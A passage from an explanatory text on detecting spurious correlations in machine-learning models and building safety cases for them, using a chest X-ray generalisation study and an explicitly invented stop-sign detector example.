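No sharper limit is possible without assumptions about the groups, because one could always define a group of the required size that contains all the errors. Knowing which class the group belongs to can lower the limit. Suppose a quarter of the birds are waterbirds, 5% of those are on land, and the model misclassifies 1% of each class. Waterbirds on land make up 1.25% of all the images, so the overall error rate shows only that their error rate is at most 80%. Applying the same formula within the waterbird class gives a limit of 20%.

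The guarantee depends on the test data coming from the same distribution as the data in use. Like a worst-group score, it still holds if a group becomes more or less common, but not if the data within the group change. The average error puts no limit on the error for a group that was absent from the test distribution.

### When the average at a new site is reassuring

Testing a model on labelled data from a new hospital is much better than assuming its accuracy will carry over, but average accuracy on the new data can also mislead. Across many benchmarks, models that do better on data from the original source also tend to do better on data from a new one. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

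Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where the pattern reverses and models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. An algorithm then searched for a subset of a given size where this reversal was strongest. They then measured the correlation between original and subset accuracy on separate models, to check that the reversal did not hold only for the models used in the search.

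The researchers also trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and on the new one was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. Both results can hold because large gains on the remaining X-rays can outweigh small losses on the subset. For example, if one model scores 2 points lower than another on three quarters of the data and 20 points higher on the rest, its average is 3.5 points higher.

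The table gives the largest subset in each of the seven test sets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| New data | Share of the data in the subset |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 75% |
| Online comments about other identity groups | 50% |
| Tissue slides from two other hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Everyday objects from another photograph collection | 30% |
| Wildlife from another camera location | 25% |
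| Sketches of objects | 6% |

In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range covers all seven test sets, and only the figures for X-rays and tissue slides concern hospitals. A correlation of −0.3 describes a tendency among many models, so the best model on average need not be the worst on every such subset.

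Some reversal might be expected by chance because the algorithm searched for subsets with this property, but two comparisons make chance an unlikely explanation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal either. Spurious cues are a plausible cause, but differences in labelling could have a similar effect. If the new hospital labels borderline X-rays differently, models that have learned the original labelling more accurately will disagree with the new labels more often.

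The search needs no group labels, but it needs hundreds of trained models and correct answers for the new data. It returns a list of images without explaining why they were selected. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision-language models to describe what the selected images had in common, the answers were too inconsistent to rely on. For the X-rays, they could use medical records instead, and found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area. A hospital choosing between several models should therefore compare them on its own labelled X-rays, both overall and separately for patients with any such conditions in its records.

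## Putting the evidence into a safety argument and judging it

Group scores, flip rates, training records and attribution maps become useful in a safety case once someone explains which claim they support and why. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. An example is the stop-sign detector from the guide to ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins requires it to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. All the test results for it below are invented.

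### A claim that tests can support

Suppose most stop signs in the training data stand on a grey pole with a junction in view. Neither the pole nor the background is on Hawkins's list of varying conditions, so the developer adds both. The natural claim is that detection does not depend on the pole or the roadside background. No finite test can establish this without exceptions, so the developer sets limits:

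> On the kinds of road in the test data, the detector finds at least 95% of stop signs within 80 metres for every combination of pole and background. Changing only the pole, or only the background, changes the result for at most 2% of signs.

The first sentence is a performance claim and the second an invariance claim. The developer makes no mechanism claim.

**Group scores.** The evaluator uses one random frame of each sign to keep the examples independent.

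| Group (invented results) | Signs | Missed | Detected | Lower limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pole, junction in view | 800 | 12 | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Grey pole, no junction in view | 400 | 8 | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Other mounting, junction in view | 300 | 6 | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| Other mounting, no junction in view | 208 | 5 | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The lowest limit only just supports the performance claim. The evaluator also tests 1,000 scenes with a grey pole and a junction but no stop sign, and the detector reports a stop sign in three of them. The false detection rate is therefore at most 0.8%, which is evidence that the pole and junction rarely trigger a detection by themselves.

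To measure the flip rate, editors make three copies of each of 600 images of signs. One copy has a different kind of background, one has a different pole, and the control has a different background of the same kind. The model's result changes for five signs with the new kind of background, three with the new pole and four with the control. The upper limits on the flip rate are 1.7% for backgrounds and 1.3% for poles, so both support the invariance claim.

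**Augmentation record.** Before augmentation, 90% of stop signs and 40% of other signs stood on grey poles. The developer edited images of all classes in the same way until 50% of each group stood on grey poles, and did the same for junctions. The record shows that neither cue predicts the label in the final training data, which is a reason to expect a low flip rate.

In the attribution audit, 31% of the detector's attribution fell outside the sign. The figure was 27% to 34% for five reference detectors whose training data had no correlation between signs and junctions, and 46% to 58% for five that the evaluator trained to depend on junctions. The audit therefore gives some further support to the invariance claim.

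The last comparison matters because the weight of evidence depends on how well it distinguishes a claim from its counterclaim, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains.

### What kind of evidence this is

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces failures back to their causes. Here, a correlation between stop signs and junctions in the training data could make the detector depend on junctions. It would then miss a stop sign with no junction in view, and the car would fail to stop if nothing else compensated.

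Burton divides evidence into direct measurements of the failure rate, evaluations of the model's weaknesses, measures taken during operation and measures taken during design. The detector's overall miss rate is a direct measurement. Group scores and flip rates count as evaluations of weaknesses, because they show where errors occur and what triggers them. Burton also includes attribution maps in this category, but only as a complement to other analyses, since they may not measure anything that leads to errors. Augmentation is a measure taken during design.

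The stop-sign example has no safeguard during operation. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists spurious correlations as a cause of false detections and addresses them with both a safeguard in the training data and checks during operation. In the stop-sign example, the car could compare its detections with a map of known signs. The developer would then have to measure what share of the detector's errors this check catches.

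Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, ask four questions about performance evidence, which give mixed answers here:

- Can the test reveal the faults in question? It can for poles and junctions, because the evaluator defined groups for them.
- Does the measured value track the required performance? It does fairly well, since both are detection rates per frame.
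- Is the sample representative? This is doubtful, because Hawkins's example uses images from German roads for a car that will drive in the UK.
- Do the results extend to unknown causes of failure? The group scores give little reason to think so.

An experiment by Burton and colleagues illustrates the first question. In a pedestrian detector, they identified ten feature maps (internal grids that record where a pattern appears) that responded mainly to the lower body. These maps were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians, but for only 5% to 25% after the researchers masked the lower half of each person. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed that these maps responded mainly to the lower body. However, in their example image, the detector still found a woman whose lower half was masked, so a drop in internal activity does not necessarily cause a miss.

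### What would defeat each item

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A group with 80% accuracy would rebut the performance claim. The table lists defeaters that would undercut the evidence.

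| Evidence | What would undercut it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Group scores | Annotators recorded the wrong mounting or background, or the signs in one group are larger or cleaner | Check the group labels, and compare signs of similar size and condition |
| Flip rate | Edits left part of the old pole, damaged the sign or covered too few backgrounds | Have people inspect the edited images, and repeat the test with better and more varied edits |
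| Augmentation record | Traces of editing predict the label, or the edits strengthened another cue | Edit all classes alike, recheck every listed cue, then retrain and retest |
| Attribution audit | Detectors that depend on the background in other ways produce equally clean maps | Try another attribution method, or drop the maps from the argument |

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported until the developer has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and possible impact even for defeaters the developer dismisses. A later assessor can then reopen the question if an assumption changes, such as when the manufacturer moves the camera.

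### A clean map beside a high flip rate

Suppose the evaluator tests advertising hoardings, a background the editors had left out. The detector misses 33 of 300 signs (11%) it had found in the original images. Control edits cause only three misses. Yet the attribution maps look as clean as before, with 30% of attribution outside the sign.

The flip rate should take precedence over the attribution maps, because the claim is about what happens when the background changes and the flip test measures this directly. The maps support the claim only if they would show more attribution on the background for a detector that depends on it. The deliberately flawed detectors made this plausible for junctions, but none of them depended on hoardings. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, with some attribution methods, even zero attribution would not rule out such dependence.

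The evaluator should still check the edits before rejecting the claim. If the software blurred the rim of each sign next to a hoarding, the flip result would be unreliable and the claim would remain unresolved until someone made better edits. The evaluator could also test the model on photographs of real signs in front of hoardings.

The good group scores are also consistent with the flip result. If hoardings stand behind 2% of signs, missing an extra 11% of those signs would raise the overall miss rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

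If the flip result is confirmed, the developer can exclude hoardings from the claim or retrain the detector with them. After retraining, the evaluator has to repeat all the tests on new signs, because suppressing one cue can increase reliance on another.

### All four items depend on the same cue list

Hoardings are a kind of background, which was on the list, but a cue missing from the list could escape all four checks. For example, Germans drive on the right, so stop signs in German images usually appear on the right, and a detector could learn to expect them there. In the UK they usually appear on the left. Hawkins describes removing German signs that UK roads don't have and comparing the two cameras, but neither step moves the stop signs to the other side of the picture.

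None of the evidence in the example would reveal this. The test images come from the same roads as the training images, and the editors leave each sign in place for both the flip test and augmentation. The attribution audit compares the sign with its surroundings, regardless of the sign's position.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the detector relies on the sign's position. If the detector is equally likely to pass all four checks whether or not it relies on position, the chance is still 20% after it passes them. An assessor who mistook the checks for four independent tests of position, and thought the detector was three times as likely to pass each one if it did not rely on position, would calculate 0.3%.

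In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use different rules for combining evidence, depending on whether it is independent. They note that independence assumptions often fail in practice, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or model. The pieces of stop-sign evidence share a model, the cue list and much of their data.

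If the list of cues is missing one, the safety case can still support the narrow claim about poles and backgrounds, but not the broader claim that the detector relies on no spurious cue. The broader claim needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the list includes every important cue. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls such claims complementary because each covers only part of the conclusion.

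*Assurance 2.0* multiplies the confidence in each separate claim. If we are 95% confident that the model does not rely on the listed cues and 60% confident that the list is complete, we can be 57% confident that the model does not rely on spurious features. Further tests that raised the 95% to 99% would add about two points, while raising the 60% to 80% would add 19.

### Evidence about cues nobody has named

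Test data from new sites can reveal a cue that nobody has named, if that cue doesn't predict the label there. For example, images from British roads would expose a detector that expects stop signs on the right. Burton and colleagues warn that a test set is likely to share the biases of the training data. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the verification data, which should help avoid this. They should also choose the sites before seeing the list of cues, so that they don't just collect more images of the same groups.

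The number of sites can matter more than the number of images. If a cue fails at 5% of sites, a sample of ten sites has a 40% chance of including one where it fails, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The evaluator should also examine the misses at each site, since a good average can hide them, as it did in the chest X-ray study described earlier. The average error still limits how high the error can be in any sufficiently large group, even an unnamed one.

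Outsiders can also search for failures. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree, and a commercial driver-assistance camera, the Mobileye 630 PRO, accepted them as real. They concluded that the camera ignores a sign's context. Such a camera might do very well in a background-swap test, yet someone could deceive it by projecting a sign where none belongs. A detector that doesn't rely on the background is therefore not necessarily safe, and the car may need another source of context, such as a map. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The developer can make it more informative by giving the same people detectors with planted flaws and recording how many of the flaws they find.

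Limits on the conditions of use reduce what the developer has to show. Burton writes the requirement as

$$\forall i \in I:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

The output of the system $M_S$ must meet the guarantee $G$ for every input $i$ that meets the assumptions $A$. Stricter assumptions leave fewer inputs to cover. Limiting the car to roads like those in the test data also excludes many situations in which an unnamed cue might fail. The case for this limit is logical rather than experimental, and the limit works only if the car can tell when it is outside it. A rule against relying on the detector near hoardings would be hard to follow without a map, because the car might not know that it had missed a sign.

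Monitoring a model in service can reveal failures that every earlier test missed. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, link measurements during operation to individual claims in the safety argument. A violation lowers confidence in a claim at once, while a period without violations raises it gradually. They tested this on a traffic-cone detector and counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. The threshold matters because a detector could miss 40% of the nearby cones in every frame and no violation would be counted.

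Their test took place in a simulator, where the correct answers were available. Because they are usually unavailable on real roads, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, consider the accuracy of an image classifier hard to assess during operation. For stop signs, later frames can partly replace the correct answers. If the detector finds a sign at 20 metres, the car can check whether it had already found it at 80 metres. This check cannot reveal a sign that the detector misses in every frame, so the developer also needs a map or reports from people. Habli and colleagues describe a score for how much an input resembles the rest of the data. The score can flag rare cases in training data and during operation, but it may not flag an otherwise ordinary image that lacks only the spurious cue.

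Recent recalls show how data from cars in service can reveal faults. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall after several Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a software update meant to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing lights or extended stop arms. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. The regulator has not yet determined the causes, which may not involve spurious cues. But the case shows why a developer should keep monitoring a fault after repairing it. Monitoring cannot replace tests before release, because it detects failures only once people are exposed to them.

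### When to narrow or reject the claim

An assessor should narrow the claim if:

- the developer says that the detector relies on no spurious cue but has tested only the pole and background;
- a group is too small to reach the required lower limit, or is missing from the test data;
- the failures occur only under conditions that the car can recognise and avoid;
- the test data come from different roads or camera positions than those planned for use.

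An assessor should reject it if:

- the flip rate exceeds the stated limit across many kinds of background, and faulty edits do not explain this;
- the only support is an augmentation record or a set of clean attribution maps;
- the developer has changed the detector since the tests and has not repeated them;
- a serious defeater remains that the developer has neither refuted nor justified accepting;
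- service data show more failures than the claim allows.
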